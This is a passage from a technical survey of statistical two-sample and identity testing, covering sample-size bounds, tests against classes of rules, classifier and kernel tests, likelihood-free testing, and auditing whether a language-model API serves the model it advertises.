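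min{k^(3/4)/ε, k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)} + 1/ε².

For a million codes and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 3.2 million, compared with 10 million for ordinary closeness testing at a TV distance of 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the leading terms of the two formulas are the same. The test checks whether the simple estimate of the entropy difference is too biased to trust, using the Z statistic of Chan and colleagues with a different cut-off.

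### Checking which language model a service runs

Many companies offer language models through online services, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. A company could save money by running a quantized copy of the advertised model, in which the model's numbers are stored with fewer digits. It could also add a watermark or train the model further without telling anyone. If the customer can run the original model or has a trusted source of its outputs, checking the service is a two-sample problem.

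Language-model output has so many possible values that long answers hardly ever repeat exactly. The classical test for finitely many values, which corresponds to a kernel that is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, would therefore have almost no coincidences to count. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) instead uses a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test rejects equality if answers from the service and the reference model match each other in significantly fewer positions than answers from the same source do.

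This kernel avoids the problem of dimension by detecting only a limited kind of difference. Its MMD² is the sum, over positions, of the squared ℓ2 distance between the two token distributions at that position. The test therefore can't detect differences in how tokens depend on one another. For example, if one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, the TV distance between them is 1, but MMD is zero because both have "yes" half the time in each position. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the kernel's limitations but find that it works well in practice, because quantization, watermarking and further training tend to change the tokens at individual positions.

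*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for the same kind of test. In its experiments, a provider sends some requests to the advertised model and others to a substitute, and the test allows 5% false alarms. When the substitute was a quantized copy of one of the smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is the power of a test that raises the alarm at random 5% of the time.

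Mixing the two models makes detection harder. If a share w of the requests goes to the substitute, MMD is w times what it would be with a full replacement, so the number of answers that guarantees detection, which scales as 1/MMD², grows by a factor of 1/w². Replacing one request in ten therefore multiplies that number by 100. Detection is harder still when the substitute is a quantized copy, because its output is already so close to the original's.

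In the 2025 experiments, the MMD between two instances of the same model could also be quite large, even when the instances came from a reputable provider. A test of exact equality may therefore reject a provider that serves the advertised model. The customer could set the cut-off above the MMD measured between instances known to be genuine, since MMD, like ℓ2 distance, allows some tolerance without requiring many more samples. But the test would then miss any substitution that changes the output less than genuine instances ordinarily differ from each other.

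## Testing against a limited class of yes-or-no rules

The Hamming kernel limits which differences a test can find. An analyst can set such a limit explicitly by choosing a class F of yes-or-no rules before seeing the data. The fooling distance is like TV, but it considers only the rules in F:

dist_F(p, q) = max |p(f) − q(f)| over all rules f in F,

where p(f) is the probability that f gives "yes" for a draw from p. The name comes from Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, who borrowed it from the study of pseudorandom numbers. A test against F must answer "same" when the distributions are equal and "different" when their fooling distance is above ε. If F contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary problem with TV.

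The simplest case is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a single measurement, where F contains the thresholds "at most t". Suppose the clinic recorded temperatures of 36.5, 37.0, 37.5 and 38.5 last month, and 36.8, 37.8, 38.2 and 39.0 this month. Three of last month's four temperatures are at most 37.5, but only one of this month's is. The gap of 0.5 is the largest for any threshold, so it is the test statistic.

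### Why about v/ε² samples are enough

To test against any class F, the manager can calculate the share of "yes" answers that each rule gives in each sample, find the largest gap between the two samples, and answer "different" if it exceeds ε/2. This works if every observed share is within ε/4 of its true probability, because the gaps are then off by at most ε/2. For a class of VC dimension v, that takes on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² records from each month, regardless of the number of possible values.

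Even if F contains infinitely many rules, they can label a finite sample in only a limited number of ways. Thresholds can label 4,000 pooled temperatures in 4,001 ways, out of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label 2m points in at most about (2m)^v ways. If the two months have the same distribution, the chance that a given labelling produces a gap of a between the two samples falls exponentially in ma². The chance that at least one labelling does so is at most (2m)^v times larger, so it is still small once m exceeds v/a² by a logarithmic factor. A finer argument removes the logarithmic factor.

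Halfspaces are a larger class. In a data set of 28-by-28-pixel images, each observation has 784 brightness values. A halfspace gives each pixel a weight and outputs "yes" if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. In d dimensions, halfspaces have VC dimension d + 1, which is 785 here. The table gives v/ε² for several classes at ε = 0.1, with constants left out.

| Class of rules | VC dimension v | v/ε² |
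|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on one measurement | 1 | 100 |
| Unions of up to ten intervals | 20 | 2,000 |
| Quadratic inequalities in ten measurements | 66 | 6,600 |
| Halfspaces in 784 dimensions | 785 | 78,500 |
| Every rule on a million codes | 1,000,000 | 100 million |

Testing in total variation (TV) distance would be infeasible for such images. Even if each pixel is only black or white, the sample size given by the closeness formula is more than 10¹⁵⁸ images.

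The constants are again large. For thresholds, 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² temperatures from each month are enough by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which is about 2,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/3. Computing time can be a greater obstacle than sample size. A test against halfspaces has to find the halfspace with the largest gap, and no known method does this quickly for arbitrary data.

The sample count in the last row of the table equals the number needed to learn a distribution over a million codes. Checking every rule in F separately amounts to learning everything about the distribution that those rules can measure, so this approach saves samples only because F is small.

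### Finding out what changed

Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke proposed this kind of distance in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (2004) to monitor data that arrive one record at a time. They define it as twice the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event in a chosen family, such as intervals or rectangles on a map. A test based on this distance also returns the event with the largest gap, which shows the user where the change is.

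They also wanted a distance that ignores differences of no practical importance. They point out that two distributions can differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 and still be 0.1 apart in total variation distance. Intervals of a realistic width have nearly the same probability under both distributions.

Kifer and colleagues' method keeps a fixed window of records from just after the last detected change and compares it with a window of the latest records, which moves forward with each new one. Short windows detect large, sudden changes, and long windows detect small, lasting ones. Because the method makes a new comparison after every record, the test statistic will eventually cross any fixed cut-off even if the distribution never changes. They therefore set the cut-off so that the probability of any false alarm in the first n records is at most a chosen value. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov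 statistic and continuous data, this cut-off is the same for every distribution, because the statistic depends only on the order of the values. The analyst can find it by simulating random numbers between 0 and 1.

The absolute gap is the same for a rise from 0 to 1% as for a rise from 50% to 51%, although the first is much easier to detect. Kifer and colleagues also propose dividing each gap by roughly the square root of the event's average probability. Suppose an interval contains none of one sample and 1% of the other, and the analyst accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm across all intervals. To detect this difference, their bound for the divided gap requires about 4,600 records in each sample, while their bound for the absolute gap requires about 1.4 million.

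### When the reference distribution is simple

The v/ε² bound covers every pair of distributions, including the hardest. Bun and colleagues give a bound that can be much smaller when the reference distribution is simple. It uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in F can match random labels:

R_m(F, p) = E max |(1/m) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)| over all rules f in F.

Here the xᵢ are m draws from p, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and f(xᵢ) is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If F can label the m observations in every possible way, some rule matches the coin tosses perfectly and R_m is 1. If F contains a single rule, R_m is about 0.8/√m. For a class of VC dimension v, R_m is at most a constant times √(v/m).

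Bun and colleagues prove that m samples, plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more, are enough for identity testing against F if R_m is at most ε/16 for the known reference distribution. Suppose F contains every rule on a million codes, but almost all of last month's visits fell under 100 equally common codes. R_m is then about √(100/m), so on the order of 100/ε² records are enough, or 10,000 at ε = 0.1, instead of 100 million.

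This month's distribution may not be equally simple, so the tester estimates the Rademacher complexity from this month's records. If the estimate is too high for the reference distribution, the tester outputs "different". Otherwise, the observed shares are accurate for every rule in F, and the tester compares them with the known probabilities.

With two unknown distributions, the same sample size is enough only if at least one of them is guaranteed to have a Rademacher complexity of at most ε/16. Without this guarantee, two months with the same distribution can both have high complexity, and a tester that rejected because of it would raise a false alarm. The manager can still use the v/ε² bound in that case, because it holds for any two distributions.

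### The birthday argument and the remaining gap

High Rademacher complexity also makes testing harder. Bun and colleagues prove that if R_m is above 4ε and m is at least a constant times 1/ε², any identity test that is right 99% of the time needs at least on the order of √m samples.

To see why, let m be one million. We draw a million records from the reference distribution and split them into two piles by tossing a coin for each record. Because R_m is large, some rule in F will usually show a gap of more than 2ε between the piles, so at least one pile is more than ε from the reference distribution. A test given random draws from that pile should return "different". But 100 draws from a pile of about 500,000 have only a 1% chance of including the same record twice. Without a repeat, they are indistinguishable from 100 fresh draws from the reference distribution, for which the test must return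 "same".

This argument is for the case where the reference distribution is known, but the bound also applies when both distributions are unknown, since any two-sample test can be used as an identity test.

The upper bound is of order m, and the lower bound is of order √m. Bun and colleagues also derive a lower bound of order √v/ε² for identity tests that must work with every reference distribution. For halfspaces in 784 dimensions at ε = 0.1, the number of images needed therefore lies between about 2,800 and 78,500, ignoring constant factors.

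No formula based on v alone can close the gap, because classes with similar VC dimensions can need very different numbers of samples. Identity testing against unions of k intervals, which have VC dimension 2k, takes only about √k/ε² samples. For 1,000 intervals and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,200 samples, compared with the 200,000 that v/ε² would give. Bun and colleagues also show that, for a fixed ε, some other classes with VC dimension at most on the order of d log d require at least on the order of d samples.

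Less is known when both distributions are unknown. Bun and colleagues cite a closeness test against unions of k separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions n. The number of samples it needs grows like k^(6/7), up to logarithmic factors, which is slower than the VC dimension grows. But that number also includes a power of 1/ε whose exponent is of order n²·2^(2^(n+1)). Ignoring constants, the exponent is 1,024 for n = 2, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

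### What the test cannot detect

A test against F can miss any difference that no rule in F shows, however large the samples. Suppose last month's images were random patterns of black and white pixels with an even number of black ones, and this month's have an odd number. No image can occur in both months, so the TV distance is 1. But the probability of any halfspace differs by at most about 0.03 between the months, so with enough images a test against halfspaces at ε = 0.1 will almost always output "same".

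Richer classes of rules detect more differences. In the clinic's ten-wave ripple, this month's density is 1 + sin(20πx) and last month's is flat. The TV distance is 0.32, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.032, because the peaks and troughs before any given time nearly cancel. The event whose probability differs most between the two months is "during one of the ten peaks", which is a union of ten intervals, so a test against such unions measures the full TV distance.

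The event that attains TV is the Scheffé set, the set of values where one density exceeds the other. In the clinic example, it is "check-up or prescription". If the analyst can assume that both distributions belong to some family, and F contains the Scheffé set of every pair in it, the fooling distance equals TV. Bun and colleagues use this to test distributions whose densities are low-degree polynomials or are constant on each leaf of a small decision tree.

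If both months' densities are polynomials of degree at most 2 in ten measurements, each Scheffé set is defined by a quadratic inequality. Ignoring constants, about 6,600 records are then enough to test TV distance at ε = 0.1. When the analyst assumed only that the densities had one bounded derivative, ten dimensions required ten million records for an L2 distance of 0.1. If the densities are not quadratic, the test remains valid for differences detectable with quadratic inequalities, but a "same" result no longer limits the TV distance.

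### A classifier's error on shifted data

Sometimes F follows from the use the data will have. Suppose the clinic has trained a rule h on last month's records to predict which patients need urgent care. For this month it has the patients' measurements but doesn't yet know who needed urgent care. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of any rule h in a class F:

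error this month ≤ error last month + dist_D + λ.

For each pair of rules in F, the class of disagreements D contains a rule that gives "yes" wherever the two differ. λ is the smallest sum of last month's error and this month's error that a single rule in F can achieve.

The proof compares h with the rule g that achieves λ. This month, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. The two rules disagree at most dist_D more often this month than last, and last month they disagreed no more often than the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound, since g's error rates in the two months sum to λ. If h was wrong 5% of the time last month, dist_D is 0.08 and λ is 0.02, then h is wrong at most 15% of the time this month.

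The manager can estimate dist_D without labels, but guaranteeing an accurate estimate takes many records. For halfspaces in 784 dimensions, Ben-David and colleagues' formula requires about 46 million unlabelled images from each data set to reduce the margin for sampling error to 0.1. With 78,500 images, the margin is above 1, so the bound is useless.

λ depends on this month's labels, so unlabelled records can't reveal it. If a new infection makes a mild fever urgent, the measurements may have the same distribution as before while h becomes much less accurate. The bound remains true because λ rises, but the manager has no warning. A two-sample test on the measurements can't help either, whatever class of rules it uses.

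Ben-David and colleagues also show how to calculate the distance with a classifier. The analyst labels one sample 0 and the other 1, then finds the rule in F that separates them with the fewest errors. If the samples have equal numbers of records and F contains the opposite of each of its rules, that rule's error rate is ½ − ½dist_F. This is the Neyman–Pearson bound with the player restricted to rules in F. Finding the best rule is usually intractable, so analysts train a classifier, such as a neural network, that may not be the best in its class.

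### Learners that may refuse the data

Many learning algorithms are guaranteed to work quickly only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. A user can't confirm this assumption, because no finite number of samples is enough to tell whether an arbitrary distribution is Gaussian or far from Gaussian in total variation (TV) distance. The user can check how often the learned rule errs on labelled data, but not whether the class contains a much better rule.

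In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) proposed testable learning to get around this problem. The learner either rejects the data or returns a rule, and it must meet two conditions with high probability. Any rule it returns must have error within ε of the best in the class, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, it must return a rule.

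The learner can therefore accept data that aren't Gaussian, as long as they are close enough to Gaussian for its guarantee to hold. Most methods check low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, and then fit a polynomial to the labels. A learner may also reject data unnecessarily. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) notes that earlier tests would reject many well-behaved distributions far from the assumed one, and gives a tester-learner for halfspaces through the origin that must accept a whole family of distributions.

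Bun and colleagues show that any testable learner can be used as an identity test against the same class. The tester labels this month's records 1 and records from the reference distribution 0, mixes them in equal proportions, and gives them to the learner. If the learner returns no rule, the distributions differ. If it returns a rule, the tester measures its error on about 1/ε² new records and reports "different" if the error is well below ½ or "same" if it is close to ½.

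This reduction turns fast learners into fast tests, but "fast" describes how the running time grows with the dimension when ε is fixed. For halfspaces and Gaussian data in n dimensions, the best running time that Bun and colleagues cite is about n^(1/ε²), leaving out constants and logarithms in the exponent. For n = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is 784¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹ steps. In some other settings, allowing a learner to refuse greatly increases the running time it needs. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that ordinary learners can run in about 2^√n time where every testable learner needs time exponential in n.

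Testable learning assumes that the rule will be used on the same distribution that the training data came from. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) drop this assumption in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their learner gets labelled training data and unlabelled data from the distribution where the rule will be used. Any rule it returns must have an error of at most ε on the new distribution, whatever that distribution is. The learner may refuse to return a rule, but not when the inputs have the same distribution in both data sets. This version assumes that one rule in the class labels both data sets perfectly. Without that assumption, the error can also include a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this.

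For halfspaces through the origin, one of their methods measures only the part of the shift that could cause errors. The training data determine the direction of the true boundary to within a small angle, so the labels are uncertain only for inputs in a narrow wedge around it. The learner counts how many new inputs fall in that wedge and refuses if there are too many. Moving inputs around outside the wedge adds no errors, so the learner can accept such a shift even if the TV distance is large.

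This method fails for halfspaces whose boundary may lie far from the origin, because nearly all the training examples may then have the same label and reveal little about the boundary's direction. In that case, Klivans and colleagues check low-degree moments to confirm that this label is also right for nearly all the new inputs. For Gaussian training data in d dimensions, the combined method takes d^(O(log(1/ε))) time, far less than checking moments alone does.

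This improvement isn't possible for some classes. For convex sets with Gaussian training data, ordinary learning takes about 2^√d time for a fixed ε, but every learner with this guarantee for shifted data needs time exponential in d.

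## Training a classifier or kernel to tell the samples apart

A test against a class of rules has to search the whole class for the largest gap, and its cut-off has to allow for chance gaps in every rule at once. Splitting the data avoids both problems. A classifier two-sample test uses one part of the data to train a single rule and the other part to test that rule alone. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give the procedure:

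1. Label last month's records 0 and this month's records 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled records and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy, the share of held-out records that it labels correctly.
5. Answer "different" if the accuracy exceeds 50% by more than chance would explain.

Jerome Friedman had proposed a related method in the early 2000s. He trained the classifier on all the records, used it to score each record, and compared the two sets of scores with a one-dimensional test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, according to *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021).

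### What accuracy is significant

Suppose the manager holds out 500 records from each month. If the months have the same distribution, the trained rule labels a record "this month" with the same probability a, whichever month it came from. It is right with probability a on this month's records and 1 − a on last month's, so on average it labels 500 of the 1,000 correctly. The number of correct labels varies most when a is ½. It then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The probability of 527 or more heads is 4.7%, so an accuracy of 52.7% is significant at the 5% level.

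If a rule has accuracy A on equal numbers of records from the two months, its probabilities of answering "yes" in each month differ by 2A − 1, so an accuracy of 52.7% corresponds to a gap of 0.054. Total variation (TV) distance is at least as large as any rule's gap, but 0.054 is only an estimate of this rule's gap. Because 52.7% is barely significant, the manager can conclude with 95% confidence only that TV is above zero. If the classifier labels 600 records correctly, the 95% lower limit on its accuracy is about 57.4%, so TV is at least about 0.15.

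Accuracy doesn't give an upper limit on TV, since a better classifier might have found a larger gap.

### Why a weak classifier is safe but less sensitive

The false-alarm calculation makes no assumption about how the classifier works. The held-out records played no part in training, so if the distributions are equal, even a badly trained network is right half the time on average. Kim and colleagues note that a permutation test is also valid for any classifier. The same cut-off would not work for accuracy on the training records, because a classifier that memorises them can reach 100% even when the distributions are equal. The same problem arises if one patient's visits fall in both the training and held-out records, since the classifier may recognise the patient.

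A weak classifier does miss more real changes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the probability of detection, which yields these values for 1,000 held-out records at the 5% level:

| True accuracy | Gap found by the rule | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 51% | 0.02 | 16% |
| 52% | 0.04 | 35% |
| 53% | 0.06 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 94% |

If the total variation distance between the months is 0.1, the best possible classifier is 55% accurate and detects the change 94% of the time. A classifier that is only 52% accurate on the same data detects it 35% of the time.

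The probability of detection depends mainly on how far the classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%, multiplied by the square root of the number of held-out records. Moving half of the held-out records into the training set therefore helps only if it increases that excess by a factor of more than about 1.41. Flexible classifiers usually need more training data, which leaves fewer records for the test.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a neural network with 20 hidden units to tell apart machine-learning papers on different topics. With 138 to 394 test examples, the network detected the difference between topics in essentially every one of 500 trials at the 1% significance level. When both samples came from the same topic, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. A quadratic-time test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detected the same differences in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair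 of topics.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also compared real photographs with images from generative networks. Tests on the raw pixels separated the two almost perfectly, no matter how good the generated images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. To compare visual quality, they first converted the images into features from a network trained on natural photographs. A powerful classifier, like any test that can use many rules, may detect a difference that the analyst considers irrelevant.

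### Testing takes less data than learning to predict

A classifier trained on few data may not learn the best possible rule, but the test can still work. Take two Gaussian distributions in 10,000 dimensions with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means a distance of 1 apart. Someone who knew both means could classify 69% of observations correctly. Suppose the analyst has 2,000 observations from each distribution and uses half of them to train Fisher's linear discriminant, which here assigns each observation to the nearer estimated mean.

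*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016), the first version of the paper by Kim and colleagues, gives a formula that puts the trained classifier's expected accuracy at only 54.3%. But with 2,000 held-out observations, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1.1 percentage points, so 54.3% is almost four standard deviations above chance, and the test will nearly always detect the difference.

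The number of observations a classifier needs to predict well grows in proportion to the dimension d. For a fixed distance between the means, the number needed for the classifier test grows only in proportion to √d, as it does for the best direct test. Kim and colleagues calculate that the classifier test's efficiency relative to the best test is 1/√π, or about 0.564, so it needs about 1.8 times as many observations to be equally sensitive. Several other linear classifiers have the same loss of efficiency relative to the corresponding direct tests.

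For arbitrary distributions and classifiers, Kim and colleagues prove the less precise result that the probability of detecting a difference approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided the true accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed amount. They recommend a purpose-built statistic when data are scarce or unstructured and the analyst can specify what kind of difference matters, and a flexible classifier when data are abundant and highly structured, such as photographs of two species of beetle.

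### When counting correct answers is optimal

Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing via classification*, give guarantees for finite samples and for the worst pair of distributions in a class. Their classifier for k codes labels a code "last month" if it occurred more often in last month's training records than in this month's, and "this month" if the reverse is true. If there is a tie, a coin toss decides the code's label for the whole held-out set.

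With a suitable cut-off, this test needs as few samples as any two-sample test over all distributions on k values, up to a constant factor. This includes the optimal dependence on the error probability δ, which Diakonikolas and colleagues had established. Gerber and colleagues had expected a classifier's yes-or-no output to discard too much information, because the optimal test for two known distributions adds up log-likelihood ratios. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's estimated probabilities to approximate the likelihood ratio, which may improve the constant factor.

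This classifier predicts very badly, but it can still detect a difference between the months. Suppose last month's visits were spread evenly over a million codes, and this month half the codes are 20% more likely and half are 20% less likely, so TV is 0.1. With 300,000 training records from each month, most codes occur too rarely for their counts to be informative, and the classifier's accuracy is about 50.2%, compared with 55% for the best possible rule. But if the manager also holds out 300,000 records from each month, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is only about 0.065 percentage points, so the classifier's accuracy is 3.6 standard deviations above chance.

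With m records from each month and m below k, the worst-case gap the classifier finds is of order ε²m/k, where ε is the TV distance. The chance variation is of order 1/√m. The two are equal when m is of order k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), the familiar term for closeness testing.

### A less accurate rule can make a better test

Chance variation also depends on how often a rule says "yes". Let g be the gap and let τ be the smaller of the two months' values of P(1 − P), where P is the probability of "yes". Gerber and colleagues prove that the test needs on the order of

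log(1/δ) · (1/g + τ/g²)

held-out records from each month. Consider a rule that says "yes" about half the time and has a gap of 0.02. Leaving out constants and the factor for δ, it needs 675 records. A rule that never says "yes" for last month's records and does so for 1% of this month's has a gap of only 0.01, but τ is zero and it needs 100 records. The rule with the larger gap has an accuracy of 51% and the other 50.5%, so training for accuracy would select the worse rule for testing.

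This matters when no code is much more common than the average. The optimal sample size is then √k/ε², or 100,000 for a million codes at ε = 0.1, instead of 215,000. Tossing a coin for every code absent from the training data makes the rule return "yes" about half the time, which adds unnecessary noise. Gerber and colleagues' rule instead returns "yes" only for codes that occurred more often in one chosen month than in the other. Such codes have a total probability of order m/k, so the chance variation falls to order 1/√k, and the gap of ε²m/k exceeds it once m reaches √k/ε².

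The choice of which month's records the rule should recognise matters, because the wrong choice can make it accept the other month's more often. Suppose half of last month's visits fell evenly under one million codes and the other half under two million further codes, while all of this month's visits fall evenly under the first million. In a small sample, the codes that occur only last month come equally from the two groups. Each code in the first group is more likely this month by 1 in 2 million, while each code in the second group was more likely last month by only 1 in 4 million. A rule that uses these codes to recognise last month's records will therefore accept this month's more often. Gerber and colleagues build a rule for each month and use separate data to choose the one with the larger gap.

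For smooth densities, dividing the cube into cells and applying the same method requires a number of samples of the optimal order, ε^(−2−d/(2s)) for smoothness s. The method is also provably optimal for Gaussian observations of a smooth signal in noise. For identity testing over all distributions on k values, the proven sample sizes exceed the optimum by logarithmic factors in some cases, and it isn't known whether a classifier test can avoid these factors. None of these results covers neural networks, whose training has no comparable guarantee.

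### Assigning a real sample to one of two simulations

Physicists used a similar count to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. They could simulate collisions with and without the particle, but they couldn't write down the probability of a given collision under either theory. They trained a classifier on the simulated collisions and counted how many real ones fell in the region the classifier selected.

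Gerber and Polyanskiy (2024), in *Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, study an idealised version of this problem. The analyst has m₁ simulated observations from each of two candidate distributions, which are at least ε apart in TV, and m₂ real observations. All the real observations come from one candidate, and the test must determine which. Let N be the number of observations that identity testing needs. For smooth densities, for Gaussian signals and for codes of which none is much more common than average, the test is possible if and only if, up to constants,

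m₂ ≥ 1/ε², m₁ ≥ N and m₁m₂ ≥ N².

For a million such codes and ε = 0.1, N is 100,000. The analyst can then choose among these combinations, with constants left out:

| Real observations, m₂ | Simulated observations from each candidate, m₁ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 |

With only 100 real observations, the analyst has to simulate k/ε² observations, enough to learn both distributions. Each tenfold increase in real data reduces the simulation needed by a factor of ten until both numbers reach N, after which more real data don't help.

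A two-sample test between the real data and one simulation would need at least 100,000 observations from each. With a second simulation, the real data set can be smaller. Gerber and Polyanskiy's test measures the squared ℓ2 distance from the real sample to each simulated sample and chooses the nearer one. Both distances include the same count of coincidences within the real sample. This count is very noisy when m₂ is small, but it cancels when the test compares the two distances.

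The comparison then depends mainly on coincidences between real and simulated records. Each candidate gives m₁m₂ pairs of one real and one simulated record. After an adjustment for how concentrated each candidate is, the correct one adds on the order of m₁m₂ε²/k coincidences, while the chance variation is of order √(m₁m₂/k). The difference becomes detectable when m₁m₂ reaches k/ε⁴, which is N².

If some codes may be common, the conditions are stricter, as in closeness testing. With equal sample sizes, the example then needs about 215,000 observations of each kind.

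### When only part of the real sample is new

Even if the new particle exists, most events in real collision data would be ordinary background. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows the real sample to be a mixture, in which a share w of events follows the distribution of the signal simulation and the rest follow that of the background simulation. The test must decide whether w is zero or at least some chosen value.

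One test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with a kernel that represents each data set as a point. The test measures how far the real data lie along the line from the background to the signal. If the smallest share of signal worth detecting is 10%, the test reports a signal when the real data are more than 5% of the way from the background to the signal.

For a million codes with none much more common than average, their result implies that the product m₁m₂ must grow by a factor of 1/w². At ε = 0.1 and w = 0.1, the product rises from 10 billion to 1 trillion, and the minimum number of real observations rises from 100 to 10,000. For smooth densities, the 1/w² factor is the same in any dimension, but the power of 1/ε grows with the dimension. A rare signal that looks very different from the background can therefore be much easier to find than a common signal that closely resembles the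 background.

The guarantee isn't optimal for very small w. The amount of simulated data it requires keeps growing as w falls, but once there are enough simulations to learn both distributions, a smaller w requires only more real data. The best possible dependence on w is unknown.

### Learning the kernel from data

These guarantees assume the analyst chose the kernel before seeing the data. A fixed kernel on raw pixels may be insensitive to the differences between real and generated photographs. A deep kernel first passes each image through a neural network, then applies a Gaussian or similar kernel to the network's outputs. Gerber and colleagues train the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation, because a large MMD² is useful only if it exceeds the noise.

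Classifier tests are a special case of kernel tests. If a test averages a function f over the real data, the kernel K(x, y) = f(x)f(y) gives the same test, apart from constants that don't depend on the real data.

The procedure splits the simulated data into three parts. The training part is used to fit the kernel, the evaluation part provides the reference samples in the test statistic, and the calibration part is used to set the cut-off. For calibration, the analyst repeatedly draws m₂ background observations and calculates the statistic as if they were the real data. The p-value is the share of these artificial samples whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real data's.

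Gerber and colleagues found that taking the evaluation data from the training data uses data more efficiently. The p-value remains valid because the real data and the calibration data are both new to the trained kernel, so any overfitting affects both in the same way. The calibration data must remain separate.

In one experiment, the background was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the alternative was two-thirds CIFAR-10 images and one-third images from a diffusion model. With 1,920 training images, the deep kernel detected the generated images more often than the classifier-based tests did. A second experiment used simulated Higgs data, with 1,000 background events and 100 signal events in the test sample. With 2.6 million simulated events, a deep-kernel test and a classifier count both reached the p-value physicists usually require for a discovery, about 1 in 3.5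 million. Calibrating such a small p-value directly would have taken about 3.5 million further events, so Gerber and colleagues used approximations to the statistic's distribution.

In both experiments, real data could partly replace simulated data, as the theory predicts. The researchers counted all the simulated data, including the part used to train the kernel, so the trade-off appears even where the theorem doesn't apply. Two experiments are too few to show how common it is.

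### Reducing the cost of splitting

An ordinary two-sample test has no simulator to supply more data, so records used for training can't be used for testing. Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss. The analyst usually divides the data into K parts, tests each part with a classifier trained on the others, and averages the results. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) uses a cross-fitted accuracy to compare outcomes between two groups after allowing for differences in other characteristics, such as age. Because the training sets overlap, the K accuracies aren't independent, and the simple coin-toss calculation no longer gives an exact cut-off.

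A permutation test can also use all the data for both training and testing if it retrains the classifier after every shuffle. Overfitting then raises the statistic for the shuffled data as well as for the real data. But with 999 shuffles, the analyst has to train the classifier 1,000 times.

### A test from generative models that needs no training

English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, avoid training altogether. Some generative models turn random noise into images by moving each point gradually from one distribution to another. English and colleagues instead move points from one month's sample to the other's, along paths fixed in advance. In a simple version, a record x from last month and a record y from this month give, at time t between 0 and 1, the blend

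(1 − t)x + ty + noise.

At t = ¼, the blend is three-quarters last month's record and one-quarter this month's. At t = ¾, the proportions are reversed. If the two months have the same distribution, swapping x and y makes no difference, so the blends at t = ¼ and t = ¾ also have the same distribution.

If last month's temperatures are 36.5, 37.0 and 37.5 and this month's are 38.0, 38.5 and 39.0, the blends of the nine pairs average 37.375 at t = ¼ and 38.125 at t = ¾, before adding noise. The test compares the full distributions of these blends using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from an equal mixture of the two. Comparing times close to 0 and 1 preserves most of the difference between the months, while at t = ½ the two distributions are identical. A permutation test sets the cut-off and controls false alarms exactly.

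With a suitable combination of narrow and broad noise, the test detects L2 distances of order m^(−2s/(4s+d)), the best possible order for smooth differences. English and colleagues prove this only when the smoothness s is above 3d/4, which is 7.5 for ten-dimensional data. Under that condition, the sample size needed to detect a distance ε grows more slowly than ε^(−8/3), which is 464 at ε = 0.1 with constants left out. The proof doesn't cover the rough, high-dimensional differences that require the most data.

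The best amount of noise depends on s. English and colleagues run the test at several noise levels and combine the results by ranking each against those from shuffled data sets, so they don't need to know s or set any data aside. This raises the smallest detectable distance only by a power of log log m. In their own experiments, the test matched or outperformed the leading kernel tests.

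## From sample sets to single inputs: when out-of-distribution detection can be learned

The tests so far evaluate a whole set of observations, but a trained classifier usually receives one input at a time. A network that classifies chest X-rays may receive an image from a new kind of scanner, or a photograph of a cat, and it should not classify either one. Such inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD): they come from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. An OOD detector labels each input "familiar" or "unfamiliar".

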